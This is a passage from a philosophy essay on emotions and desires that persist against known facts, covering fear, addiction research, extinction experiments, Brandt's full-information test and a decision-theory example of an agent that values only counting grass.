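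One difficulty comes from a puzzle about belief that the logician David Makinson introduced in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. Whether or not it does, she believes at least one falsehood, yet she seems modest rather than irrational. So a guarantee of being wrong isn't always a fault. Grzankowski could reply that his principle concerns just two attitudes to a single thing, while the author spreads her risk of error over hundreds of statements. That probably separates the cases, but it means that the guarantee alone doesn't explain the fault.

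It can also be hard to tell whether a fear and a judgement concern the same thing. Thomason imagines being afraid of a spider on the bathroom floor because it is creepy-crawly, not because she thinks it could hurt her. Learning that it isn't venomous would not change her fear, and there would be no conflict for Grzankowski to explain.

Majeed doubts that any single answer covers all these cases. He accepts that recalcitrant emotions seem irrational, but denies that we know in what way or how seriously, and thinks we shouldn't yet judge theories of emotion by how much irrationality they attribute to these emotions. A sudden fear with no judgement behind it differs from a fear that rests on an unconscious judgement, though either can conflict with what the person consciously thinks. Irrationality can also be judged by several standards. A tourist on safari who mistakes a wild lion for a tame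 one may be frightened anyway. His fear responds to a real danger, as fear is meant to, even though he thinks he is being silly.

A critic might answer that most of these standards apply to any misplaced fear, including that of someone who thinks Fido is vicious. Only the conflict with judgement is specific to recalcitrant emotions, so the critic could set the other standards aside. Majeed replies that our intuitions are too coarse to show which standard they depend on. But his lion example shows that a well-chosen case can separate two of the standards.

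### When beliefs cannot reach the emotion

The usual explanation is that these emotions persist because they are cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs can't influence the process that produces them. The philosopher Paul Griffiths holds that surprise, fear, anger, disgust, sadness and joy can occur as "affect programs", evolved responses whose mechanism can class Fido as a danger regardless of what Owen believes about him. One proposal, from a post on the philosophy blog iCog, is that emotions are recalcitrant to the extent that they are impenetrable.

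If "impenetrable" only meant that beliefs don't change the emotion, this explanation would just restate what we already knew. It needs independent evidence about how the emotion arises. The iCog post cites McRae and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that rethinking a situation reduced emotions less when the perceptible features of a stimulus had triggered them than when people's own appraisal of an event had. As the post notes, this evidence isn't conclusive, and it suggests a difference of degree.

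Many emotions do fade when people learn new facts. In Mitchell's example, he hears someone call his friend's claim idiotic and begins to feel indignant, but the feeling goes when another person tells him the word was "idiomatic". A frightened passenger would likewise calm down on learning that she was in a flight simulator. Pendoley argues that emotions usually follow our changing beliefs, and that this makes them more like thoughts than sensations. By contrast, a straight stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight.

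Mitchell thinks some emotions persist because an emotion presents its object as demanding the response, so a cool judgement to the contrary seems to lack authority. He suggests that his indignation about "idiotic" gave way either because it had barely started or because he learned that nothing offensive had been said. But safety statistics are also evidence that the danger isn't there, and they leave the nervous passenger as frightened as before. Perhaps the difference is that the plane is still shaking after she learns the statistics, whereas Mitchell has no insult left to attend to once he hears the right word. This doesn't explain every case, however. Mitchell notes that people who dream that their partner has cheated can wake up resentful and stay that way for some time, though they know at once that nothing happened.

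It is also unclear how far this applies beyond fear. In *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a *Synthese* call for papers with a January 2027 deadline, the guest editors say that most analyses have concerned fear and, to a lesser extent, anger. They ask whether gratitude, relief or boredom might be less resistant.

### Persistence as a mark of rationality

If Owen's aversion survives weeks of going over Fido's blameless record, it is rational by Brandt's test, as Ruth's dislike of dogs would be. Yet his fear seems irrational to everyone, including Owen, precisely because it persists despite those facts.

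Impenetrability makes it hard to side with Brandt. If beliefs can't affect the process behind the fear, Owen would have been just as frightened if the record had shown that Fido had bitten six people. The test would have given the same result whatever the facts were, so it can't show that the facts support his aversion. Sennett's proposal to call a desire non-rational when the facts don't affect it fits this case much better. But if Owen's fear is only partly impenetrable, it may weaken after a year of daily reflection, and the verdict will depend on how much repetition the test requires.

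On Grzankowski's account, surviving full information can even count against a fear. Ordinarily, when a fear conflicts with a judgement, either could be wrong. But a fully informed Owen has no false beliefs about Fido's record, so if he is also right to conclude that Fido isn't worth fearing, the fear must be wrong. However, that conclusion isn't one of the facts he was given. The two hikers at Yellowstone would both still be afraid after the test, and we would have to ask each of them what they think of the risk to find out that only one hiker's fear conflicts with their judgement.

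Not every persistent emotion is an error. Thomason mentions people whose unease led them to leave situations that were in fact unsafe, though they had no concrete evidence of danger at the time. Full information would vindicate them by supplying that evidence. But full information might not help Huckleberry Finn, whom Pendoley offers as an example of someone with a recalcitrant emotion that seems admirable. Huck hides Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although he judges on reflection that he ought to turn him in. Huck could learn every non-evaluative fact about Jim and still keep both his sympathy and his bad principles, in which case Brandt's test would give no grounds for criticizing either.

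## Desires that persist against known facts

Desires can also persist against known facts, sometimes with far worse consequences than Owen's fear of Fido. *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction* (Burdman, 2024) describes a case from February 2022, when nearly a hundred people in Greater Buenos Aires used cocaine from a batch that contained traces of a much more dangerous drug. Twenty-four died and another seventy went to hospital in critical condition. Three of the survivors were back in hospital the day after they left because they had used what remained of the same cocaine.

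Other counts differ. *Cocaína adulterada con opioides en la provincia de Buenos Aires* (Parajón, Baez, Barrio and colleagues, 2023) lists 124 officially notified cases, 82 hospital admissions and 19 deaths, and mentions unofficial counts of 253 people affected and 24 dead.

How much the three survivors knew matters more for the philosophical question. The provincial health minister said in El Cronista's *La insólita revelación de Kreplak tras el alta* that they had gone home on the Wednesday night and come back on the Thursday, so they had about a day to take in what had happened. They probably didn't know what was in the cocaine, because forensic experts didn't confirm until the following week that it contained carfentanil, a very powerful opioid, as the Buenos Aires Times reported in *Authorities identify substance cut with 'contaminated cocaine' that killed victims* (2022).

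Nobody has published personal information about the three, and Burdman only assumes that they were addicted. They may have been in denial about the danger, or believed in it while in hospital and then begun to doubt it. They may also have given too much weight to the chance of being lucky. In a police recording, someone hears how ill two men became after taking the drug, asks for some anyway and says, "In my case, it's gonna be fine". If the three thought the same, they hadn't really taken in the facts, and their case doesn't show a desire surviving full information. But Burdman asks us to suppose that they clearly understood the risk. Why would they still *want* this particular cocaine?

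### How desires normally weaken

Burdman distinguishes an occurrent desire, which a person feels at a particular time, from a standing desire, which is a lasting disposition to have such feelings. Someone who often wants ice cream has a standing desire for it even while asleep. He thinks two things normally weaken a standing desire.

A desire can fade because of a contrary judgement or bad experience. Emilio grew up in the country and loved hunting with his father. After he left for college, he gradually came to think that hunting for sport was wrong, and in time he lost the desire to hunt. Ann loves heavy metal and has always wanted to go to a live concert. When she finally goes, it is too loud and too hot, and she hates the crowd. If the next few concerts are just as bad, we would expect her to lose interest in going.

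Ann has learned something about concerts, so losing her desire looks like a correction. Emilio changed his mind about the value of hunting, perhaps without learning any new fact about it. If a full-information test leaves out evaluative facts, he could know every fact it includes and still not change his mind. Those facts would weaken his desire only if they first changed his view of hunting's value.

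Addictive desires respond much less to either influence. Some smokers believe for years that smoking is bad for them, and think less of themselves for not stopping, but want to smoke as much as before. Burdman quotes a drinker from an interview study who would wake up "hung over and miserable and puking" and then drink again. Burdman calls such desires extraordinarily recalcitrant. He means that the lasting disposition resists change, whereas D'Arms and Jacobson were mainly concerned with single bouts of emotion. He also treats recalcitrance as a matter of degree, since many people without addictions also keep wanting things they disapprove of.

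### Irresistible, strong or stubborn

Addicted people can usually choose when and where to take a drug, and Burdman cites experimental and clinical studies in which they refrained when they had the right incentives. This evidence counts against describing addictive desires as irresistible, as philosophers often have. If the desires were irresistible, the three survivors' beliefs about the cocaine would have made no difference to what they did.

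A more cautious view is that the desires are just very strong. Burdman makes three objections. First, "strong" is ambiguous, since a desire can feel intense without moving anyone to do much. Second, in many studies, people with addictions rarely rate their cravings near the top of the scale. Third, a tennis player may want to win her first big tournament more than almost anything without losing any control over what she does.

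He thinks addictive desires differ from other desires in how long they last and how often they return. A single craving may be a passing thought that the person can easily dismiss, but it may come back many times a day. Suppose someone has twenty cravings a day and resists each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. Her chance of resisting all 140 cravings in a week is 0.99 to the power of 140, or about one in four, so she will probably relapse even if none of them is strong.

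The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge put much more weight on intense urges. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they cite a meta-analysis in which a one-unit increase in measures of craving and exposure to drug cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. They also point out that craving depends on where people are. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight. Moderate ratings of craving could therefore miss short surges, especially if people gave the ratings somewhere they never take drugs.

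This weakens Burdman's second objection, but it doesn't restore the simple view that addictive desires are strong, because intense urges alone don't explain why the disposition to have them persists through years of regret. Burdman also allows that one could call addictive desires strong if that meant the disposition is strong, and then little disagreement remains.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Berridge's theory, first published in 1993, offers an explanation of why the disposition lasts. Drugs can make part of the brain's dopamine system more reactive in vulnerable people, and it may stay that way for years after they stop taking the drugs. This system produces what they call "wanting", in quotation marks, a pull towards a reward and towards the sights and places that go with it. It doesn't produce liking, the pleasure of the reward itself. So a person can come to "want"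 a drug more and more without enjoying it any more.

Some of the evidence comes from rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant areas. They wouldn't eat, drink or pursue any other reward, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they still made the facial movements that normally go with a pleasant taste. For evidence in people, Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers. Those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over that time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory therefore allows for addicts who still enjoy the drug, though some critics have assumed it doesn't.

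In a more extreme experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat came across a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though there was no sign that the stimulation made the shocks pleasant.

"Wanting" in this sense differs somewhat from what philosophers usually mean by desire. In one study, cocaine users could press a button for saline or a button for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A philosopher who thinks that Radioman has only a disposition to turn on radios could say that these users have only a disposition to press the button. A conscious craving for a cigarette is more clearly a desire, and according to the theory, its urgency often comes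 from the same system that produces "wanting".

If the theory is right, many of the facts that people give smokers are about the wrong thing. Suppose Dora learns that she barely enjoys fifteen of her twenty daily cigarettes. This fact about liking should weaken her desire if she wants cigarettes for the pleasure, as Ann wanted concerts, but it may do little to a desire that no longer depends on pleasure. Thinking about the facts could even strengthen the desire, because vividly imagining drug use can trigger "wanting". If Dora follows Brandt's instructions and pictures a cigarette every time she pictures her lungs, she may end the exercise wanting to smoke.

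### The salt experiment

An experiment with rats shows that wanting can also change when the facts stay the same. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who co-authored the theory) and Berridge trained twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. Each time, a tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing.

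The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. After at least fifty pairings of levers and tastes, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of sodium. None of the rats had been in this state before.

The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before, and they still ignored the third lever. Once their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the very salty solution since the day of the test.

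So the rats began to want salt, which had repelled them, without learning anything new about it. They had only ever found its taste disgusting, and they didn't taste it again until after they had approached the lever. Their bodies were signalling a lack of sodium, which could count as new information about themselves, but they don't seem to have inferred from it that salt would now be good. In some earlier experiments that Mike Robinson and Berridge mention, rats short of sodium didn't perform the actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it in their new state. If rats could infer the new value of salt, they should have performed those actions without tasting it first.

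The experiment has limits. The rats needed a stored memory of which lever went with saltiness, so old information was essential. Most of them also made "liking" movements while the lever was out, so this isn't a clear case of wanting without liking. The rats weren't addicted to anything, so the suggestion that a change in the brain could similarly turn drug cues into objects of craving is an inference from the result.

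Even so, the experiment raises a problem for full-information tests that is separate from the recalcitrance of smokers, whose desire can persist when their knowledge changes. The rats' desire reversed while their knowledge of its object stayed the same. People experience a milder version of this when they want bread less after lunch than before, though they know the same things about it. A theorist who asks what Dora would want if she were fully informed must therefore also say whether she would be hungry, tired or in withdrawal. If the theorist specifies that she is well fed and calm, the result depends partly on that condition and not on the facts alone.

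### The manipulative love interest

Some recalcitrant desires don't involve drugs. In *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire*, Grzankowski describes someone, whom we can call Petra, who has started seeing a new love interest. The man disappears for stretches of time, sends ambiguous messages and behaves in untrustworthy ways. Petra judges that he is manipulative and almost abusive, and that seeing him would not be good in any respect. Yet she keeps checking her phone and longs to see him.

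It is important that Petra sees nothing good in it at all. A judge who reluctantly sentences a guilty person because she sees some good in doing so isn't being inconsistent. Many smokers are more like the judge than like Petra, since they think the next cigarette would be pleasant but smoking it would be a mistake. Their desire may be unwise to act on and as stubborn as Burdman says, but it doesn't strictly conflict with what they believe about the cigarette.

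Petra does seem inconsistent, and Grzankowski argues that two popular theories of desire can't explain how. On one theory, wanting something means that it appears good to you. The bent stick is a problem for this theory too, because people who see through an illusion have done nothing wrong, and the theory implies that Petra hasn't either.

On the other theory, to want something is to *believe* that it is good, so Petra believes both that seeing the man would be good and that it wouldn't. Grzankowski thinks this attributes too serious a mistake to her. If she had both beliefs, she could conclude in one step that seeing him is both good and not good, and she isn't making such a simple logical mistake. Beliefs may also have to meet higher standards than desires, because forming a belief is something a person does. And people who plainly contradict themselves are hard to understand, whereas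 we have no trouble understanding Petra. In an example Grzankowski borrows, a boy selling lemonade for 12 cents takes a quarter, gives back 11 cents and sincerely insists that this is the right change. He seems to have every other relevant belief right, so we can't work out what he thinks.

Grzankowski applies his solution for recalcitrant fear, replacing danger with goodness. A desire is fitting if its object is good, so either Petra's desire is unfitting or her belief is false. He calls such a pair a "misfit".

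The solution depends on desires having a standard to meet, and philosophers disagree about what it is. In *Desiderative Truth*, Lauria argues that a desire is correct when its object *ought to be*, which isn't the same as its being good. For example, Kevin has played in the park for two hours and throws a tantrum because he wants to stay. Staying might be good, but Lauria still thinks the desire is capricious. By his standard, someone could be in a misfit if she believed that what she wants would be lovely but needn't happen. Hume would say that desires have no such standard, so Petra's longing can't be wrong in the way her belief can.

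A misfit also doesn't show which attitude is at fault. On the simple desire-fulfilment theory, getting what Petra wants for its own sake does her at least some good, so her belief about the man is false. Brandt would say much the same if her desire survived cognitive psychotherapy. To defend our assumption that she is right about the man and should stop wanting to see him, we need a standard of goodness that her persistent desire doesn't affect.

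### Disowned and endorsed desires

Petra and a smoker who is trying to quit both disown their desires and would be glad to lose them. Ruth's desire to treat animals is different. Suppose she knows about the hours, the bills and the bites, and still wants to do it for its own sake. She is pleased that she wants to. Her desire has also persisted despite the facts, but it doesn't conflict with anything she believes or judges.

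The two kinds of persistence need different explanations. Someone who disowns her craving has drawn a conclusion against it from the facts, but that conclusion hasn't weakened the craving. Ruth has made no judgement against her desire, so its persistence needn't mean that something has gone wrong with the way her judgements affect her desires.

Whether someone endorses or disowns a desire doesn't prove whether it is sound. A woman whose parents taught her to be ashamed of resting may disown a sensible wish to rest, and people can keep endorsing a desire by refusing to believe facts that conflict with it. Burdman cites a study in which heavy coffee drinkers were much more reluctant than others to accept reports that caffeine harms health. A full-information test is useful here. If the reports were true and a coffee drinker had to accept them, she might no longer approve of her third cup. Or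 she might decide that it was worth the risk, and then her endorsement wouldn't depend on denial.

An endorsed desire can be recalcitrant too. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a willing addict, who is happy to want his drug. His desire conflicts with nothing he thinks, so nothing has yet tested how stubborn it is. Burdman says we would have to ask what would happen if the addict changed his mind about the drug, and predicts that he would still want it. Ruth, by contrast, would probably stop wanting to spend her days giving animals veterinary treatment if she came to believe it did them more harm than good.

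## Experiments on whether information removes likes, fears and habits

We can only guess that Ruth would stop wanting to treat animals if she came to believe that treatment harmed them. Psychologists have studied smaller versions of the same question by giving people a liking or a fear in the laboratory, changing what they know, and measuring how much of the liking or fear remains.

### Feelings that outlast the information behind them

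Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, taught 19 American undergraduates who knew no Chinese the supposed meanings of 20 Chinese characters. Ten meanings were pleasant, such as "peace", and ten were unpleasant, such as "disease". The students then looked at pairs of characters, one of each sort, and said which they preferred. They chose the one with the pleasant meaning 73.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

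After a short break, they read on the screen that these weren't the real meanings. They learned new, neutral ones, such as "calendar", and chose between pairs again. Although they seemed to have accepted the correction, they still mildly preferred the characters that originally had pleasant meanings, choosing them 59.6% of the time.

Sherman and Kim ran a second study to test whether the students just wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices. None of the 22 students in it chose before the correction, and the preference was still 57.5%. A third study tested whether students kept their preference because they didn't believe the correction. Its 19 students received a published guide to Chinese characters and could look up the true meanings themselves. Their preference fell from 70.0% to 59.5%. When they later had to pick the word closest to each character's meaning, they were right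 84.2% of the time. In pairs where a student got both characters right, the old preference was no weaker, at 62.4%.

Sherman and Kim conclude that correcting the facts does little to change a feeling, but their results support a weaker claim. In the first study, the students' preference fell from 23.7 percentage points above indifference to 9.6 points above it, a drop of more than half. The correction may not have caused all of that drop, because the study had no uncorrected group to show how much the preference would have faded anyway.

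In a fourth study, with 18 students, the new meanings had the opposite feel. For example, a character for "peace" turned out to mean "deformity". The students' preferences reversed, and they chose the originally pleasant characters only 35.6% of the time. Hume might ask whether the old liking had gone or whether a new dislike merely outweighed it. If some of the liking had remained, the new preference should have been weaker than the original one, but it was about equally strong. This is weak evidence that the old liking had gone, because the study had only 18 students.

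The liking that changed in these studies was intrinsic, though very slight, because preferring the look of one character to another isn't a means to anything. But it isn't clear that the liking ever depended on a belief. The students had repeatedly seen each character next to its supposed meaning, and seeing the word "peace" might have made a character attractive even to someone who knew the word had nothing to do with it. If so, correcting the belief wouldn't have affected the cause of the liking. A group who saw the same pairs, but knew from the start that the words were random, would have helped to show whether the belief mattered.

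Sherman and Kim also describe an experiment on patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that severely damages memory. The patients saw photographs of men described as good or bad. Twenty days later, they remembered nothing of the descriptions but still felt differently about the men. Their feelings no longer depended on the information that had produced them, just as Ruth's interest in animals no longer depends on her aunt's story about her grandfather. In another study, women with a suspicious mammogram remained anxious about breast cancer after further tests found none. This is weaker evidence, because a woman might sensibly take the scare as a reminder that she could still get the disease.

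### Likings formed by pairing

In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike a neutral thing because it has appeared together with something they already like or dislike. Advertisers use this when they photograph a car beside a beautiful view. To test whether the liking can be undone, experimenters repeatedly show people the thing on its own. According to Brandt's learning theory, these extinction trials should make the liking fade.

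Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988) reported in *Once in contact always in contact* that likings learned by association resist extinction. They were investigating whether learning to like something differs from learning that one thing signals another. If it does, the resistance makes sense. When a bell that has always come before food rings without any, the animal's expectation turns out to be wrong. But a woman who likes a tune because an old friend used to hum it doesn't expect the friend to walk in whenever the radio plays it, so hearing it without the friend there doesn't contradict any expectation.

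A later meta-analysis by Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, contains evidence that extinction trials can weaken conditioned likings after all. Luck and Lipp (2017), in *Verbal instructions targeting valence alter negative conditional stimulus evaluations*, cite it for the finding that a conditioned dislike fades more slowly than the bodily reactions that come with it. With enough trials, both can return to where they started, but people often still dislike the thing a little when the experiment ends. The trials may also change what people report about a thing without changing their underlying response to it.

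So repeated experience can weaken these likings, but slowly, and they may last for weeks if nothing interferes. They change more readily when the thing appears with something of the opposite kind, or when people change their minds about whatever it was originally paired with. Suppose Dora likes a brand of biscuits because advertisements showed them with an actor she admires. If she learns that he cheats his staff, she may go off the biscuits too. Brandt's test would then count her liking for the biscuits as irrational, even though she learned nothing new about them.

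### Telling people that the shocks have stopped

Fear experiments separate information from experience more cleanly. In instructed extinction, an experimenter repeatedly gives people a shock after showing them a picture, then tells them there will be no more shocks. If their reaction changes the next time they see the picture, before they can learn from experience that the shocks have stopped, the information must have changed it.

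Luck and Lipp (2015), in *To remove or not to remove?*, did this with 78 students, who watched two men's faces appear on a screen. An unpleasant but not painful shock followed one face all eight times it appeared and never followed the other. While they watched, the students turned a dial to rate how pleasant each face was, and electrodes measured tiny changes in their sweating. By the end of this stage, they sweated more at the face that came before the shocks than at the other, and liked it less.

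The experimenter then came in, apparently to check the electrodes, and told 54 of the students that they wouldn't get any more shocks. The other 24 heard nothing about it. When the faces next appeared, the uninformed students still sweated more at the shock face in the seconds when a shock was due, and the informed students didn't. It made no difference whether the experimenter had also taken off the electrode that delivered the shocks. But informed and uninformed students alike still rated the shock face as less pleasant, and the information had no detectable effect on how much they disliked it. (Nine of the informed students said afterwards that they hadn't believed it. Leaving them out gives the same pattern, with weaker statistical support for the effect on sweating.)

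In related experiments, reported in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, Luck and Lipp (2015) also measured how strongly people blink when startled, a reaction that increases when they are looking at something unpleasant. Telling people that the shocks were over reduced this reaction at once, but again did not reduce the dislike. To check whether people were simply giving the ratings they thought the experimenters wanted, Luck and Lipp described the experiment to a separate group and asked what would happen. This group predicted the reverse, that the dislike would shrink and the bodily reactions would persist.

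Psychologists have been doing such experiments since 1937, and Luck and Lipp (2016), in *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning*, found much the same pattern across them. Telling people usually reduces the bodily signs of fear or makes them fade faster, but it hasn't changed reported dislike. The bodily signs mostly persist, however, when people fear pictures of snakes and spiders, and perhaps also when a very painful shock produced the fear. In one set of experiments with such shocks, a tenth of the participants refused to go on. Owen's history is more like the experiments with very painful shocks than the usual ones, since the dog that attacked him could have killed him.

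These results don't show that information removes fear and leaves dislike. Sweating isn't specific to fear, and people show the same pattern when they are waiting for something harmless. The informed students may only have stopped expecting a shock. An expectation is a belief, or close to one, so Hume would have predicted that information would change it. But the students disliked the man's face, and nothing the experimenter told them about the shocks gave them a reason to find him better-looking or nicer than before.

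Luck and Lipp's 2017 experiments tested whether information about the man himself would have more effect. After the usual shocks, half of 32 students learned that the man whose face had preceded the shocks raised money for a homeless shelter and was about to teach children in Africa. They also learned that the other man was in prison, in one version for setting fire to an elderly neighbour's house. Their preference reversed. In a second experiment, good news about the first man and neutral news about the other removed the difference in liking but not the difference in sweating. Nobody had told these students that the shocks would stop, so they could reasonably still expect one.

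It is roughly true that information works if it is about the right thing, so that news about shocks changes the expectation of shocks and news about a man changes how much people like him. But in the first experiment, the difference in sweating also disappeared, although the students had heard nothing about shocks. In the second, it also disappeared when the story gave a *bad* character to the man whose face preceded the shocks. The stories may have affected sweating in other ways, by making the faces more interesting or upsetting. They were also hardly neutral. One described the man as "passionate about helping people in need", although Brandt bans evaluative language from his procedure.

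It is also uncertain whether news that the shocks have ended leaves dislike unchanged. *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* (Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues, 2020) compared three groups of 40 students. One group heard nothing about the shocks ending, another was told that they were over, and a third was told this and also had the shock electrode removed. All three then saw each face twelve times without shocks, and the groups' ratings of the faces afterwards didn't differ significantly. But that isn't evidence that the groups were alike, and the study's Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data, didn't support that view either. The evidence that students still disliked the shock face was strong in the uninformed group, moderate in the informed group and weak in the group without the electrode. The news may therefore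 reduce dislike a little, perhaps by helping people learn from the harmless presentations that follow.

### Fears that come back

A fear that has faded can return without any new learning. In their review, Luck and Lipp say this can happen just because time has passed, because the person meets the feared thing in a different setting, or because she has an unexpected shock unrelated to it. They follow the psychologist Mark Bouton in concluding that extinction doesn't erase the original fear memory. A person who sees the picture many times without a shock forms a second memory, that the picture is safe, but this memory is tied to the circumstances in which she formed it, so in other circumstances the original memory may bring the fear back.

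Wendt and colleagues brought 112 of their students back the next day to see whether information makes extinction last. By the end of the first day, no group was still showing more sweating or a stronger startle for the shock face than for the other face. The next day, the students' startle was again stronger for the shock face, even before anyone attached the shock electrode. The difference in sweating returned only once the electrode was on. Being told on the first day that the shocks were over made hardly any difference to how much of the students' fear returned.

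A student with no electrode on her ankle presumably knows that she can't get a shock. Her sweating seems to reflect that knowledge but her startle doesn't, which makes her somewhat like Hume's man in the cage. Wendt and colleagues suggest that the two reactions draw on separate memory systems. They also mention the simpler possibility that startle is measured closer to the moment when a shock would come.

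In another experiment that Wendt and colleagues cite, safety information helped people the next day only when the experimenters gave it to them again. This gives some support to Brandt's insistence on repetition, though perhaps not for his reasons. The second telling may have worked as a reminder, because people could reasonably wonder whether the earlier assurance still held.

A fear's return shows that extinction didn't erase all of it, but extinction may still have erased some. Still, Bouton's account makes it harder to say what it means for a desire to survive the facts. Suppose Ruth has spent a month at her kitchen table picturing the old labrador next door, and no longer minds the thought of dogs. Then she goes into a farmyard, a sheepdog barks, and she is as uneasy as ever. Her aversion is irrational if we test it in the kitchen, where it hasn't survived, but rational if we test it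 in the farmyard, where it has. Brandt could ask her to reflect in farmyards too, but there will always be another place she hasn't tried.

Clinicians have the same difficulty with patients. According to Luck and Lipp's review, between one third and two thirds of people who recover from an anxiety disorder through treatment relapse within eight years.

### Warnings on cigarette packs

Trials of warnings on cigarette packs are closer to Dora's case than experiments on what students learn in half an hour, because they concern an established habit. Researchers give some smokers packs with a picture of what smoking can do and others packs with a text warning, then compare what the two groups think and how much they smoke. In some of these trials, the pictures changed what smokers thought but not how much they smoked.

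Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day may see the warning on the pack twenty times, each time just before lighting up. Such warnings probably come as close as anything outside philosophy to Brandt's requirements of vividness, repetition and good timing. The match is imperfect because warnings are meant to persuade, and smokers can stop noticing them or buy a case to cover them. But comparing text and picture warnings that convey the same danger tests whether vividness has any effect beyond that of the fact itself.

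The number of cigarettes someone smokes is a measure of behaviour, so it is less useful for finding out what happens to the desire. A smoker might want cigarettes less but keep smoking as many out of habit, or might cut down by resisting cravings as strong as before. Even a successful warning might leave a smoker's liking for cigarettes unchanged and affect only her decision about whether the pleasure is worth the risk.

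### How much of Brandt's learning theory survives

Brandt's argument requires that thoughts can substitute for events, and Piper objected that he never showed how. Experiments on instructed extinction give Brandt some support. A single sentence from an experimenter can immediately extinguish a learned reaction to a face, which otherwise takes several presentations of the face without a shock. But instruction works best on reactions that depend on expecting something, and for those it needs no repetition or special vividness. Learning that the shocks have stopped, like learning that the village practice is closing, removes a belief, and whatever depended on that belief tends to go too.

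Brandt's theory was also supposed to explain how facts could wear down a desire that rests on no belief. The nearest thing to such a desire in these experiments is a liking or dislike for something in itself, and bare facts affected these attitudes least. What Brandt called counter-conditioning works better. Experimenters can change these attitudes by pairing the thing with something of the opposite kind, or by supplying information that itself arouses an opposite feeling. Inhibition also works, but slowly. Much of Brandt's description of how *experience* changes likings therefore holds up, except for the suggestion that extinction is a kind of unlearning.

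How much *reflection* could achieve is still largely untested. Almost everyone in the extinction experiments saw the actual picture without a shock, whereas Brandt wanted people only to think about such things. None of the experiments had people picture the facts every day for a month, so they can't rule out that this would work.

Studies of conditioned likings also don't directly test long-held final goals. A student who slightly prefers one Chinese character to another has had the preference for a few minutes, has made no plans around it and wouldn't mind losing it. The man who counts blades of grass has organised his life around counting. Even if a trivial liking can outlast a correction, a lifelong goal might not, because the student had no reason to examine her preference, while the grass-counter has a great deal at stake if his goal turns out to be a bad one. His goal could be either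 more or less responsive to information than her preference was.

Luck and Lipp made up the stories about the kind man who was about to teach in Africa and the prisoner who had burned down a neighbour's house. They attached the stories to photographs from a research database, swapping the faces around from one student to the next. The students' likings still reversed. True stories might have had the same effect, but the reversal didn't depend on the students learning anything true about the men in the photographs.

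## Whether an arbitrary final goal could survive all the facts

There are two arguments that a man who has organised his life around counting blades of grass could keep that goal under full information, though no experiment has tested such a case. One concerns whether facts could make the goal irrational, and the other whether they would remove it.

The normative argument descends from Hume's doctrine that only false suppositions make a passion unreasonable:

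1. A non-evaluative fact tells against a desire only by showing that a belief on which the desire rests is false.
2. Some final goals don't rest on any belief.
3. So no non-evaluative fact can make those goals irrational.

The psychological argument doesn't mention rationality:

1. Whether taking in a fact removes a desire depends on how the agent's mind works.
2. There could be an agent whose mind works in such a way that no non-evaluative fact would remove its arbitrary final goal.
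3. So there is no guarantee that full information would remove an arbitrary final goal.

Neither argument establishes the other's conclusion. Even if the normative argument is sound, learning the facts might still remove the goal, as it can remove a taste for tripe. If every possible agent lost interest in counting grass after learning the age of the universe, the universe's age would still not be a criticism of counting grass. And if some agent would keep counting grass no matter what it learned, doing so might still be irrational, as Owen's fear of Fido seems to be.

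The first premise of the normative argument is the most doubtful. Parfit, for example, thinks the fact that something would be agony is a reason to want to avoid it, and that a person can ignore this reason without having any false beliefs.

### An agent that values only grass

The psychological argument needs an agent that could learn anything and keep its goal. Decision theory supplies a simple one. In the standard model, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility:

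EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

In words, we multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the plan will lead to it, then add up the results.

Suppose the agent's utility for a day equals the number of blades of grass it counts. It can spend the day at the east lawn or the west lawn. At the east lawn it would count 8,000 blades if the grass is long, but only 2,000 if somebody has just mown it, because the clippings hide the stubble. At the west lawn it would count 5,000. In the morning, the agent thinks there is a one in ten chance that somebody has just mown the east lawn. The expected utility of going east is therefore 0.9 × 8,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 7,400, compared with 5,000 for going west, so the agent sets off for the east lawn.

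On the way it meets the groundsman, who says he mowed the east lawn at dawn. The expected utility of going east falls to 2,000, so the agent turns round and goes west. The news changed the probabilities in the formula, P, but not the agent's valuation of outcomes, U. It still prefers a day with 8,000 blades to a day with 5,000, and it would go back to the east lawn if it learned that the groundsman was joking.

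Other facts might not even change the plan. If the agent learns that its sister is ill, but her illness won't affect how much grass it counts, the expected utilities of its options stay the same.

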